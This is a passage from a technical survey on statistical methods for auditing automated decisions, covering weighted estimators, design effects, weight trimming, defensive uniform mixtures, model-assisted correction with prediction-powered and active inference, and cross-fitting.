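Setting every $a_i$ to 1 gives the Hájek estimator from the earlier section. Datta and Polson list three situations in which, according to a standard textbook, this estimator is preferable to Horvitz–Thompson: the values are all close to their average, the sample size varies by chance, or units with large values have small chances of selection. The elephant example fits the first situation. An audit with a good risk score is the opposite of the third, because it gives likely errors larger chances of selection.

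A model-based statistician would go further and drop the selection chances from the estimate. The owner's estimate relies on the belief that Sambo is average for the herd, and how he chose Sambo doesn't affect whether that is true. Datta and Polson tested such an approach in simulations. They gave 1,000 groups different chances of being observed, from 1% to 99%, and drew samples of 100 cases. When the groups' true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, the typical error was about 15 percentage points for Horvitz–Thompson, 10 for Hájek and 7 for a Bayesian estimate that ignored the chances.

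In that simulation, the chances of selection were unrelated to the outcomes. Datta and Polson show that when they are related, the Bayesian estimate has a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. The bias equals the covariance between the outcomes and the chances, divided by the average chance. An auditor who samples by risk creates such a covariance on purpose. In the earlier stratified sample, ignoring the chances gave an error rate of 2.25% instead of 0.65%. A better model would include the risk score, but with few reviews of safer decisions, it would have to extrapolate from riskier ones, with little evidence that the same pattern holds.

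Survey statisticians who rely on selection chances can answer that the circus chose bad ones. A Horvitz–Thompson estimate is precise when $y_i/\pi_i$ is about the same for every unit, but under the circus plan this ratio was nearly 5,000 times as large for the other elephants as for Sambo. If the circus had set the chances in proportion to the elephants' old weights, each elephant would have had about a one in 50 chance, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have equalled Hájek's. This answer seems the most useful one for auditors because they choose the chances themselves.

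### The same failure in an audit

Suppose the auditor in the running example wants to catch many errors and splits the 2,000 reviews into 100 for the low band, 400 for the middle and 1,500 for the high. Reviewers find about 312 errors on average, compared with 13 when every decision has an equal chance of review. Every decision still has some chance of review, so the estimated error rate is unbiased.

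But each low-band review now represents 9,000 decisions, so one error there adds 9,000 to the estimated number of wrong decisions, when the true number for the month is 6,500. In 82% of months reviewers find no low-band errors, and the estimate averages about 4,700. In the other 18% it averages at least 13,700. The estimate is within 500 of the true number in only about 4% of months.

The standard error is 0.41 percentage points, more than twice what it is with equal chances. An auditor would usually not know this, because they must estimate the standard error from the same sample. As under Neyman allocation, a month with no low-band errors usually gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, but this now happens in 82% of months instead of 7%.

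Hájek's reply does not help here. With a fixed number of reviews in each band, the weights always add up to one million, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. Using the bands' predicted error rates as the $a_i$ makes no difference either, for the same reason.

### Design effect and effective sample size

Leslie Kish, an American survey statistician, gave auditors a convenient way to express such losses in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance from an equal-chance sample of the same size. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

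$$\text{deff} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{plan}}}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{equal}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{deff}} .$$

The plan with 100, 400 and 1,500 reviews has a design effect of 5.2 and an effective sample size of about 385. Its 2,000 reviews therefore give an estimate of the error rate about as precise as 385 equal-chance reviews would.

Calculating this requires the true variance. Kish also proposed a shortcut that needs only the design weights $w_i$ of the reviewed cases:

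$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in S} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2} .$$

The shortcut assumes that the weights have nothing to do with the outcomes and that outcomes vary equally throughout the population. Risk-weighted audits break both assumptions deliberately, and the results can be badly misleading:

| Reviews in low, middle and high bands | Kish's shortcut | True effective sample size |
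|---|---|---|
| 1,800, 180, 20 (proportional) | 2,000 | 2,150 |
| 1,350, 516, 134 (Neyman) | 1,620 | 3,640 |
| 100, 400, 1,500 | 123 | 385 |

Neyman allocation is as precise as an equal-chance sample with 1.8 times as many reviews, but the shortcut makes it look worse than equal chances. The large weights fall on low-band decisions, whose outcomes vary least, so they add less error than the shortcut implies. If the large weights fell on the decisions with the most variable outcomes, the shortcut would make the plan look better than it was.

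The shortcut is still useful as a warning, because it is correct when the risk score doesn't predict errors. If every band had an error rate of 0.65%, Neyman allocation would be as precise as about 1,620 equal-chance reviews, and the lopsided plan only as precise as 123. An auditor can calculate these figures before anyone reviews a case.

When errors are rare, estimating the true variance from the month's reviews is no safer. In a typical month with no low-band errors, the lopsided plan would appear to have an effective sample size of about 7,800.

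An effective sample size also applies to only one quantity. The lopsided plan is poor for estimating the overall error rate but excellent for estimating the high band's error rate, because an equal-chance audit would need 150,000 reviews to put 1,500 of them in that band.

### Trimming large weights

Weight trimming caps the weights after the auditor has drawn the sample. Suppose the auditor cuts the low-band weight from 9,000 to 2,000 and still divides by one million. The standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.12 percentage points. But the low band now contributes an average of 400 wrong decisions to the estimate instead of 1,800, so the estimated error rate averages 0.51%, a downward bias of 0.14 points.

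Statisticians often judge this kind of trade-off by the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Its square root, a measure of typical error, is 0.18 points for the trimmed estimate, less than half the figure for the unbiased estimate. Even setting the low-band weights to zero, which discards all evidence about 900,000 decisions, gives a typical error of only 0.20 points.

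That comparison makes trimming look better than it is, because it assumes the low band's error rate is known. An auditor with 100 low-band reviews cannot tell how large the bias is. If a software change doubled the low band's error rate to 0.4%, there would be 1,800 more wrong decisions a month, but the trimmed estimate would rise by only 400 on average. The usual confidence interval does not account for the bias either. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, warn that clipping the weights introduces a systematic bias.

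The estimated error rate also depends on the divisor. After trimming, the weights in the example add up to 300,000. Dividing by that sum, as the Hájek estimator does, would give about 1.7%.

With some trimming rules, the bias shrinks as the sample grows. In 2008, Edward Ionides proposed a ceiling equal to the average weight times the square root of the sample size. With 2,000 reviews and an average weight of 500, the ceiling is about 22,400, so the rule would not trim the troublesome weight of 9,000.

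Yu, Lu and Li (2018), in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, go further and set any weight above a threshold to zero. They choose the threshold by testing whether averages of the weights follow a normal distribution. In one of their simulations with 10,000 draws, the mean squared error was about 190 to 690 times smaller than with a mixture that took 10% of its draws from the original distribution. Their method assumes the discarded region contributes very little to the total. An auditor cannot assume this about the low band, which contains more than a quarter of the errors in the running example.

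### Adding a uniform share

Changing the sampling plan beforehand can prevent enormous weights without introducing bias. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) proposed a way to do this for importance sampling, a simulation method that generates rare but important events more often than they would naturally occur and gives them smaller weights to compensate. Importance sampling had a reputation for being risky, because a poor choice of which events to favour could ruin the estimate.

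Hesterberg's remedy was to draw a fixed share of the sample from the original distribution. In an audit, this means giving a share $\lambda$ of the reviews to equal-chance selection and the rest to a risk-based plan with chances $\pi_i$. The combined chances are

$$\pi_i^{*} = \lambda\,\frac{n}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_i .$$

The second term cannot be negative, so $\pi_i^{*}$ is at least $\lambda n/N$, and the design weight satisfies

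$$\frac{1}{\pi_i^{*}} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{N}{n} .$$

No weight can exceed $1/\lambda$ times the weight under equal chances. If half the reviews are chosen with equal chances, the largest possible weight in the running example is 1,000, regardless of the risk-based plan.

The limit on the weights also limits the variance. Under Poisson sampling, with $Y$ wrong decisions in the population,

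$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i^{*}}-1\right)y_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{N}{n}\,Y - Y \;=\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\operatorname{Var}_{\text{equal}} + \left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)Y .$$

The last term is tiny when reviewers see only a small share of the decisions. A half-uniform plan therefore has at most about twice the variance of a plan with equal chances. In the running example, its standard error is at most 0.25 percentage points, even if the score is worthless or misleading. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the equivalent limit for simulations.

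Hesterberg tested the idea on a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Concentrating 40 draws around the top 1% of values reduced the mean squared error for the probability of that top 1% to about 1/36 of its level under ordinary sampling. But the mean squared error for the distribution's average rose from 0.025 to 16.4. Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution reduced the error for the average to 0.096 and made the estimate for the top 1% only slightly worse. This protection is valuable in an audit that reports several rates from one sample.

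### A half-uniform version of the bad plan

Halving the lopsided plan leaves 50, 200 and 750 reviews in the three bands. Adding 1,000 uniform reviews, which split 900, 90 and 10 across the bands, gives 950, 290 and 760. The table compares this plan with several others that have different uniform shares. As before, the last column assumes a 0.65% error rate in every band.

| Uniform share | Low | Middle | High | Expected errors found | Standard error (points) | If the score is worthless |
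|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 400 | 1,500 | 312 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 270 | 378 | 1,352 | 282 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 525 | 345 | 1,130 | 237 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 950 | 290 | 760 | 163 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1,375 | 235 | 390 | 88 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The half-uniform plan finds about 163 errors, twelve times as many as equal-chance sampling, and has a lower standard error, 0.16 points. Equal-chance sampling would need about 2,550 reviews to match that precision. One error in the low band now adds about 950 to the estimated total instead of 9,000.

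Hesterberg usually sets the uniform share between 10% and 50%, and uses more when the plan is unreliable or there are several quantities to estimate. In this example, precision is best at about 80% uniform because the risk-based plan is so lopsided. An auditor who also wants to catch errors could reasonably stop at 50%, since raising the share to 75% lowers the standard error by only 0.01 points but finds about half as many errors.

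Drawing a share of the reviews uniformly adds little error even when the original plan is good. Replacing half of the Neyman allocation with uniform reviews raises the standard error from 0.133 to 0.138 points. If the score turns out to be worthless, the same change lowers the standard error from 0.200 to 0.187 points.

To get this precision, the auditor should weight the two halves together, giving every reviewed decision the weight $1/\pi_i^{*}$, whichever half selected it. If the auditor calculated a separate estimate from each half and averaged the two, the 50 low-band reviews in the risk-based half would keep their very large weights, and the standard error would be 0.31 points instead of 0.16.

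### When the risk-based plan is nearly perfect

A uniform share can increase the variance substantially if the other plan is almost perfect. For example, when auditors estimate a total amount and select items in proportion to a size that closely tracks each item's amount, the variance can be close to zero, and adding uniform reviews disturbs that proportionality.

*Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) addresses this with control variates, quantities whose totals the auditor already knows. Each plan's selection chances qualify because they add up to a known number over the whole population. If the sample overestimates a known total, the auditor can use the size of the error to correct the estimate of interest. With the best correction, as He and Owen show, the variance is no higher than if the auditor had used only the cases drawn by the best plan in the mixture. With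 two plans and half the draws from each, the variance is at most twice what it would be if all the draws came from the better plan, even if nobody knows which plan is better. In practice the auditor must estimate the correction, which adds a small bias that becomes negligible in large samples.

Hesterberg found that corrections of this kind make little difference when estimating small probabilities. They are therefore more relevant to estimating amounts of money than to estimating the share of decisions that are wrong.

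### Choosing the share from data

Hesterberg also suggested choosing $\lambda$ from a trial study. The auditor reweights the trial sample to estimate the variance for each candidate $\lambda$, then picks the one with the lowest estimate. The method depends on how much information the trial sample contains about the rare errors.

Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues study simulations in which the sampling plan is learned from earlier data. Their upper limit on the variance has two terms. One grows with the plan's inaccuracy and shrinks as the defensive share rises, and the other grows with the defensive share. Balancing the two makes the share proportional to the square root of the plan's inaccuracy, so if more data cut the inaccuracy to a quarter, the share should halve. The rule gives no starting value, but it supports keeping a large uniform share for a new score and reducing it gradually as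 evidence accumulates.

Li and colleagues turned the choice into a full procedure in 2025. Their estimator uses the reviews to correct a model's predictions, so their plan favors cases where the prediction is likely to be far from the truth. A parameter $\rho$ sets the position between a score-driven plan ($\rho=0$) and uniform sampling ($\rho=1$). Moving between the two in a straight line gives Hesterberg's mixture. They recommend a geometric path instead, which makes the chance of review proportional to $\pi_i^{1-\rho}$.

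If the original chances are proportional to risk, going halfway along the geometric path makes them proportional to the square root of risk, which is the best rule for counting errors. Even from the lopsided plan, going two thirds of the way gives about 1,365, 467 and 168 reviews and a standard error of 0.134 points, almost as good as Neyman allocation. But the geometric path does not guarantee Hesterberg's limit on the weights. A chance of zero stays zero until $\rho$ reaches 1, whereas a straight-line mixture with any uniform share makes it positive.

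To choose $\rho$, Li and colleagues begin with a burn-in period in which they collect every label, and these labels count towards the budget. They use them to estimate $\hat e_i^2$, the expected squared gap between prediction and truth for each case. A computer then tries many values of $\rho$ and picks the one with the smallest

$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}},$$

which is the part of the estimated variance that depends on the plan.

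This search fails if the score-driven plan already sets its chances in proportion to $\hat e_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that plan minimises the sum, so the search always chooses $\rho=0$, however poor the estimates are. Li and colleagues therefore assume that each $\hat e_i^2$ may be wrong by some amount $\epsilon_i$, limit the overall size of these mistakes to $\sqrt{\sum_i\epsilon_i^2}\le c$, and choose the $\rho$ that does best in the worst case. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives the worst case directly:

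$$\sum_i \frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}}\right)^2} .$$

The second term penalizes large design weights, and a larger $c$ pushes the plan towards uniform sampling. The value of $c$ is chosen by cross-validation, which means testing different values on data held back from the fitting.

### The guarantee and the survey evidence

Li and colleagues prove that if the estimated $\rho$ converges to the best value as the sample grows, the resulting variance is no higher than that of either uniform or score-driven sampling. The estimate converges if $\hat e_i^2$ approaches the true expected squared gap, the best $\rho$ is unique, and every chance of review stays above some fixed positive number. The guarantee therefore applies to large samples, and it covers the worst-case version only if that version also converges to the best $\rho$. Otherwise, only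 experiments support the worst-case version. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bad limit on the mistakes can leave the plan too close to uniform or too far from it.

Their main test used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. The task was to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging while collecting only some of the answers. When the researchers trained the predictive model on little data, score-driven sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and its results varied much more between trials. A few extreme selection chances caused most of these problems. The 90% intervals were wider as a result, but they still contained the true value about as often as intended.

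Score-driven sampling also did worse than uniform sampling when the burn-in was short, and gradually overtook it as the burn-in grew. The robust plan did at least as well as both at every burn-in length, and it moved away from uniform sampling as the error estimates improved. Results were similar for US census data on age and income. In three text-labelling tasks that used a language model's stated confidence as the score, the robust plan was almost never worse than the alternatives.

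The gains can be modest. In an artificial test with 1,400 labels, the score greatly underestimated the errors in one region. Score-driven sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, which is 13% lower than uniform sampling, while the robust plan had 1,491, which is about 6% higher.

Rare errors would be a harder test than approval ratings, because a short burn-in may reveal nothing about the safest decisions. In the running example, about 180 of 200 uniform burn-in reviews would fall in the low band, and 70% of the time those 180 would include no errors. Further cuts to the band's reviews would then appear harmless in the search, as they can after a small pilot for Neyman allocation. Only the penalty on large weights would protect the estimate, and the auditor would have to set that penalty from the same uninformative data. A fixed uniform share is safer for a first audit because it does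 not depend on estimates from the burn-in.

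## Correcting the estimate with the audited system's own scores, from 1976

So far the auditor has used the risk score only to choose which decisions to review, but the score can also improve the estimate afterwards. Every one of the million decisions has a score, so the auditor can see whether the reviewed cases happened to be riskier than the rest and adjust for it. Statisticians call an estimate model-assisted if it starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with the reviewed sample. *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation* (Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, 1976) studied two estimates of this kind. An auditor can use the score for choosing cases, correcting the estimate, or both, and in the running example the two uses help by very different amounts.

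### The difference estimator

Let $f_i$ be the predicted chance that decision $i$ is wrong. The difference estimator of the error rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i} .$$

The first term is the predicted error rate for the whole month. The second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of how far off the predictions are on average, based on the residuals $y_i-f_i$ of the reviewed cases.

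Suppose the auditor in the running example predicts error rates of 0.2%, 3% and 20% for the low, middle and high bands, and reviews 2,000 decisions chosen with equal probability. By chance, the sample contains 30 high-band decisions instead of the expected 20, along with 1,790 from the low band and 180 from the middle. Reviewers find 15 errors, or 0.75%. The average prediction is 0.749% in the sample but 0.65% for the whole month, so the difference estimate is 0.65% + 0.75% − 0.749%, or about 0.65%. The adjustment corrects for chance differences between the scores in the sample and those in the whole month, but not for chance variation in the number of errors within a band, such as finding six errors in the low band when three or four would be typical.

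The proof that the estimator is unbiased uses the same indicator $I_i$ as the Horvitz–Thompson proof:

$$\mathrm{E}(\hat p_{\text{diff}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{E}(I_i)\,\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

On average, the predictions subtract the same amount from the second sum as they add to the first, however inaccurate they are. They must be fixed before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise $f_i$ could depend on $I_i$ and the second step would fail.

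A bad score can still make the estimate less precise. If the predictions in the example were five times too high, at 1%, 15% and 100%, the estimate would remain unbiased, but its standard error would be 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.18 without the score.

### The regression estimator

The regression estimator guards against this by letting the data decide how far to trust the predictions:

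$$\hat p_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} + b\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{f_i}{\pi_i}\right) .$$

Setting $b=0$ gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and $b=1$ gives the difference estimate. In an equal-chance sample of fixed size, the best value of $b$ is the covariance of $y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. For the predictions that are five times too high, the best $b$ is 0.2, which corrects their scale. The auditor can also replace the single score with a regression on several known characteristics, such as the product, the amount and the customer's history.

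The estimate is exactly unbiased if $b$ is chosen in advance. Estimating $b$ from the reviewed cases adds a small bias, as with control variates, and also adds noise, especially when errors are rare. In the running example, an estimate of $b$ from 2,000 equal-chance reviews would typically be off by about 0.4, because it depends mostly on the 20 or so reviews in the high band.

### Prediction-powered and active inference

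Machine-learning researchers have recently taken up the same estimators. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, combines a model's predictions for every case with human labels for a few. For an average, its basic estimate is the difference estimator when every case is equally likely to be reviewed. A later version, PPI++, tunes the weight on the predictions, which corresponds to $b$ above.

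Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also vary each case's chance of review, so that people label more of the cases where the model is unsure. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* traces this kind of estimator back to Cassel and colleagues. The newer work adds ways to use any machine-learning model and estimate other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

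Under Poisson sampling, the variance is the Horvitz–Thompson variance with residuals in place of outcomes:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{diff}}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-f_i)^2 .$$

Zrnic and Candès's formula has an extra term, $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/N$, because they treat the cases as random draws from a wider population. An audit of one month's decisions does not need this term.

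If decision $i$ has a true probability $p_i$ of being wrong, its expected squared residual is $p_i(1-p_i)+(p_i-f_i)^2$. The first part is unavoidable chance and the second is the model's mistake. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for the square-root rule then gives the best chances of review:

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)+(p_i-f_i)^2} .$$

In practice the auditor has to guess the size of the residuals. For numerical outcomes, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the absolute gap between prediction and truth. For yes-or-no outcomes, they predict the more likely answer and set the chance of review in proportion to $2\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of a yes. They report that active inference can need over 80% fewer labels than a classical method.

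Their yes-or-no rule is a poor choice for rare errors. Even in the high band, a decision is more likely to be right than wrong, so the model would predict "right" every time and the difference estimator would reduce to Horvitz–Thompson. The chance of review would be proportional to $p$, which makes the estimate no more precise than equal chances would. This happens because the rule uses the average absolute residual, $p$, instead of the root mean square residual, $\sqrt p$. The two are similar when outcomes are evenly balanced but very different when $p$ is 0.002.

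### Why correction does little for rare errors

The table shows the standard error in the running example for each combination of the two uses, with 2,000 reviews and accurate predictions for the three bands.

| Chance of review | Score not used in the estimate | Score used to correct the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Based on the score | 0.135 | 0.133 |

Correcting the estimate from an equal-chance sample reduces its variance by about 7%. Using the same bands to choose the cases reduces the variance by about 44%, and correcting the estimate after that reduces it almost no further.

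As with proportional allocation, the gain is small because almost all the variation is within the bands. The first term on the right is that part, and the second is the variation between bands:

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{0.00646} = \underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)}_{0.00602} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2}_{0.00044} .$$

Correction can remove only the variance between the bands. Predicting a 0.2% chance of error for a low-band decision is accurate, but if the decision turns out to be wrong, the residual is still 0.998. Choosing cases by score reduces the variance by making each uncertain decision in the sample represent fewer others, though the residuals stay as large as before.

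Suppose instead that a better model picks out 5,000 decisions that contain 4,500 of the month's 6,500 errors. Correcting an equal-chance sample would then reduce the standard error from 0.180 to 0.111 points, and the best allocation would reduce it only slightly further, to 0.103. But an organisation with such a score would probably fix those 5,000 decisions before they took effect, leaving the audit with the errors that the score could not predict.

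### Measuring the two gains separately

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the two uses of a score on four datasets that people had already judged in full. Three recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The fourth recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answers that 19 question-answering systems gave to 1,000 questions each. They hid the human judgments and revealed a quarter of them at a time, changing either the sample or the estimator while holding the other fixed.

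Sorting the cases into ten bins by score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size was the simplest step and gave the largest consistent gain. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher for the preference data and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. The gain disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the scores, so it came from the information in the scores.

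With the bins in place, even the best possible linear correction, calculated with every human judgment known, reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Without bins, a fitted linear correction had reduced it by about 6% to 38% on the preference data. Bins and corrections largely remove the same variation, so an auditor who has already stratified by score gains less from adding a correction.

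Changing the allocation had a wider range of effects. Score-based allocation reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The choice of comparison also matters when judging more elaborate methods. The robust version of active inference beat its own equal-chance control for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling from score bins for only four.

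### Human review weighted by dollars

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used a score in both ways to estimate how much money American foundations and charities gave universities for research from 2020 to 2024. These donors describe the purpose of each grant in a few words on their tax returns. The 799,675 grant records, worth $126.4 billion, had only 121,070 distinct descriptions, and one of them, "Education", covered $13.9 billion.

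A rule-based program and three language models labelled every description. Their totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Three people then independently read a sample of 651 descriptions and together settled the 152 on which they had disagreed. The sample was drawn from six strata based on the three language models' votes, and within each stratum, descriptions that covered more money were more likely to be chosen. After correction with the human labels, eight sets of predictions gave totals within $0.4 billion of each other. The main estimate was $13.49 billion, with a 95% interval from $12.8 billion to $14.2 billion.

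Correction narrowed that interval by only 3%, because the strata already captured most of the information in the models' predictions. In simulations that assumed accurate predictions, correction divided the variance by about 7 when the 651 descriptions came from an equal-chance sample, but by only 1.1 under the stratified design. The factor of 7 is far larger than any in the running example because research grants are not rare, the models usually recognise them, and an equal-chance sample's total varies widely depending on which of the largest descriptions it includes.

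Koomullil next tested ways of using a small review budget. He hid the human labels for the 651 descriptions and counted every label a plan used, including those for training. The plan he tested most closely used the first quarter of the budget to review descriptions chosen in proportion to their dollars, then trained a model on those labels. It chose the remaining descriptions by averaging two sets of selection probabilities, one proportional to dollars and the other to dollars times the predicted uncertainty, $\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$.

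With 100 reviews, the typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% lower than the $2.35 billion from sampling by dollars without a model. The estimate was about as precise as one from 200 reviews chosen by dollars alone. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

In a separate replay, most of the gain came from correcting the estimate with the model's predictions, as the theory implies for a sharp score. The model had already learned from two thirds of the labelled descriptions, and each plan reviewed 100 of the remaining 218 or so. The typical error was $1.08 billion for an equal-chance sample without predictions, $0.27 billion for the same kind of sample with correction, and $0.16 billion when the plan also chose cases by dollars times uncertainty.

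The 42% saving depends partly on whose labels are treated as correct. When Koomullil used a single reader's labels or the majority vote, with the plan's model tuned on the plan's own labels, the saving was between 9% and 36%. The total also ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion, depending on the reader. That spread is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, and no correction based on the models' scores can reduce it.

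### Confident mistakes

The proof shows that wrong scores from the system under audit do not bias the estimate. An auditor may still reasonably hesitate to use them, because a system that is confidently wrong can mislead the auditor about which decisions to check.

Suppose the score implies that low-band decisions have a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, when the true figure is one in 500. If the auditor uses the predicted uncertainty to set the number of reviews in each band, only about 256 of the 2,000 reviews go to the low band. The standard error rises to 0.26 points, which is worse than if every decision had an equal chance of being reviewed. In 60% of months reviewers find no low-band errors, so the calculated interval is again too narrow.

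The same thing happened to the system in Liu and colleagues' study whose mean squared error rose by 71.7%. Its highest-scoring answers had scores close to 1, which implied that the evidence supported nearly all of them, but people judged 23% of them unsupported. Score-based allocation cut the reviews of those answers from 25 to five.

The researchers also deliberately made the scores more or less confident. Sharpening them, so that a probability of 0.8 became 0.94, increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while softening them, so that 0.8 became 0.67, reduced it in 20. An auditor with no evidence about the scores' calibration therefore has good reason to soften them before using them to allocate reviews. Mixing in some uniform reviews gives similar protection and also limits the size of the weights.

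Agreement among several models cannot safely replace calibration. In the grant study, all three language models differed from the human answer on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, while Koomullil would have expected 0.2% if their mistakes were independent. Predictions based only on the models' votes, without human labels, were nearly all close to 0 or 1. When these predictions guided 100 reviews, the typical error was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion when reviews were chosen by dollar amount and the estimate was corrected with the same predictions. At some budgets, the 95% interval contained the true value only 46% of the time.

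Confidence intervals can be too narrow even when the formulas behind them are unbiased. Liu and colleagues tested allocations learned from a pilot, with an unbiased estimate of the error rate and an unbiased estimate of its variance. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was too low in a typical sample, and very high estimates in a few samples brought the average up to the right level.

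### Scores that change between versions

A software update does not bias the difference estimator if the auditor uses the scores on record before the draw and reviews a new sample each month. The estimate can be biased if someone can change the scores after the draw. An organisation that set the predictions for all 998,000 unreviewed decisions to zero would lower the estimated error rate from about 0.65% to about 0.001%, because reviewers would not check any of the altered predictions. The auditor should therefore store the scores before drawing the sample.

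Scores can change without bad intent. Koomullil ran his three language models again less than four weeks later, with slightly revised instructions. The models gave the same label as before (research, not research or unclear) on 91%, 95% and 98% of the sampled descriptions.

Updates do more damage when an organisation stops reviewing and relies on an old audit. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes a method for Amazon's product listings that uses one audit to estimate how often a classifier catches defects and how often it raises false alarms. Until the next audit, the method uses those two rates to adjust the classifier's counts, with the same formula that corrects for reviewers' mistakes, so it works only while both rates stay the same.

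Suppose an audit shows that a classifier flags 60% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of right ones. If the true error rate is 0.65%, it flags 0.89% of all decisions, and the formula correctly gives 0.65%. If an update then doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%, the classifier flags 1.38% and the formula gives 1.48%. The reported error rate has more than doubled although the decisions are no worse, and only new reviews would reveal the mistake.

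### Models trained on the reviewed cases

Training a model on the month's own reviews to improve the predictions breaks the condition that they be fixed before sampling. In an extreme case, the model memorises the 2,000 reviewed decisions and predicts "right" for all the others. Every residual in the sample is then zero, so the correction is zero too. If reviewers found 13 errors, the estimate is 13 in a million, or 0.0013%, with a calculated standard error of zero. Ordinary overfitting also makes the residuals and the calculated standard error too small, but to a lesser degree.

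Cross-fitting is the usual remedy. The auditor randomly divides all one million decisions, reviewed or not, into, say, ten groups. For each group, the auditor trains a model on the reviewed cases in the other nine and uses it to predict the label of every decision in the group. This way, no decision's own label affects its prediction.

Koomullil proves that this estimate is unbiased under Poisson sampling. The prediction for decision $i$ depends only on which other decisions were sampled, and Poisson sampling selects each decision independently. With a fixed sample size, the selections are not independent, so a small bias is possible. In 400 simulated repetitions of the grant sample under each of three assumed truths, the average estimate was within 0.11% of the true total, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

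Predicting each reviewed case with its own group's model and each unreviewed case with the average of all ten models can bias the estimate, because the prediction then depends on whether reviewers saw the case. Koomullil gives an example with two cases and a true total of 1, in which this estimate averages 0.875 even under Poisson sampling.

An auditor can also train the model on earlier reviews and estimate the error rate from later ones only, but this wastes the earlier reviews. In *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, Kluger and Bates (2026) show how to combine several rounds and still get valid intervals in large samples. Their method requires every case's chance of selection in each round to stay above a fixed minimum.

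### Accepting confident labels without review

Accepting the labels the models are confident about, and using all the reviews on the rest, can make the confidence interval unreliable even when few of the accepted labels are wrong. Koomullil tested this with a rule intended to keep wrong labels below 5% of the accepted dollars. The rule accepted 48% of the money, and the labels were wrong on only 0.2% of that amount. The 95% interval contained the true total 93% of the time with 25 reviews of the remaining descriptions, but only 47% of the time with 100.

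More reviews made the interval less reliable because they reduced only the sampling error in the remaining descriptions, so the interval narrowed around an estimate that still contained the undetected mistakes among the accepted labels. With a looser limit of 10%, the rule accepted 98% of the money and the interval contained the true total at most 8% of the time. By also reviewing a random sample of the accepted labels, the auditor could estimate those mistakes and include them in the interval.

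## Selecting cases while decisions are still being made, from 1985

The sampling plans described so far start from a finished list. The auditor knows how many decisions were made that month and what score each one had, and can calculate each decision's chance of review before drawing the sample. In a decision stream, the auditor must choose cases while the list is still growing, using only the information available at that moment. The total is unknown, and a holiday or a software fault may double the volume overnight.

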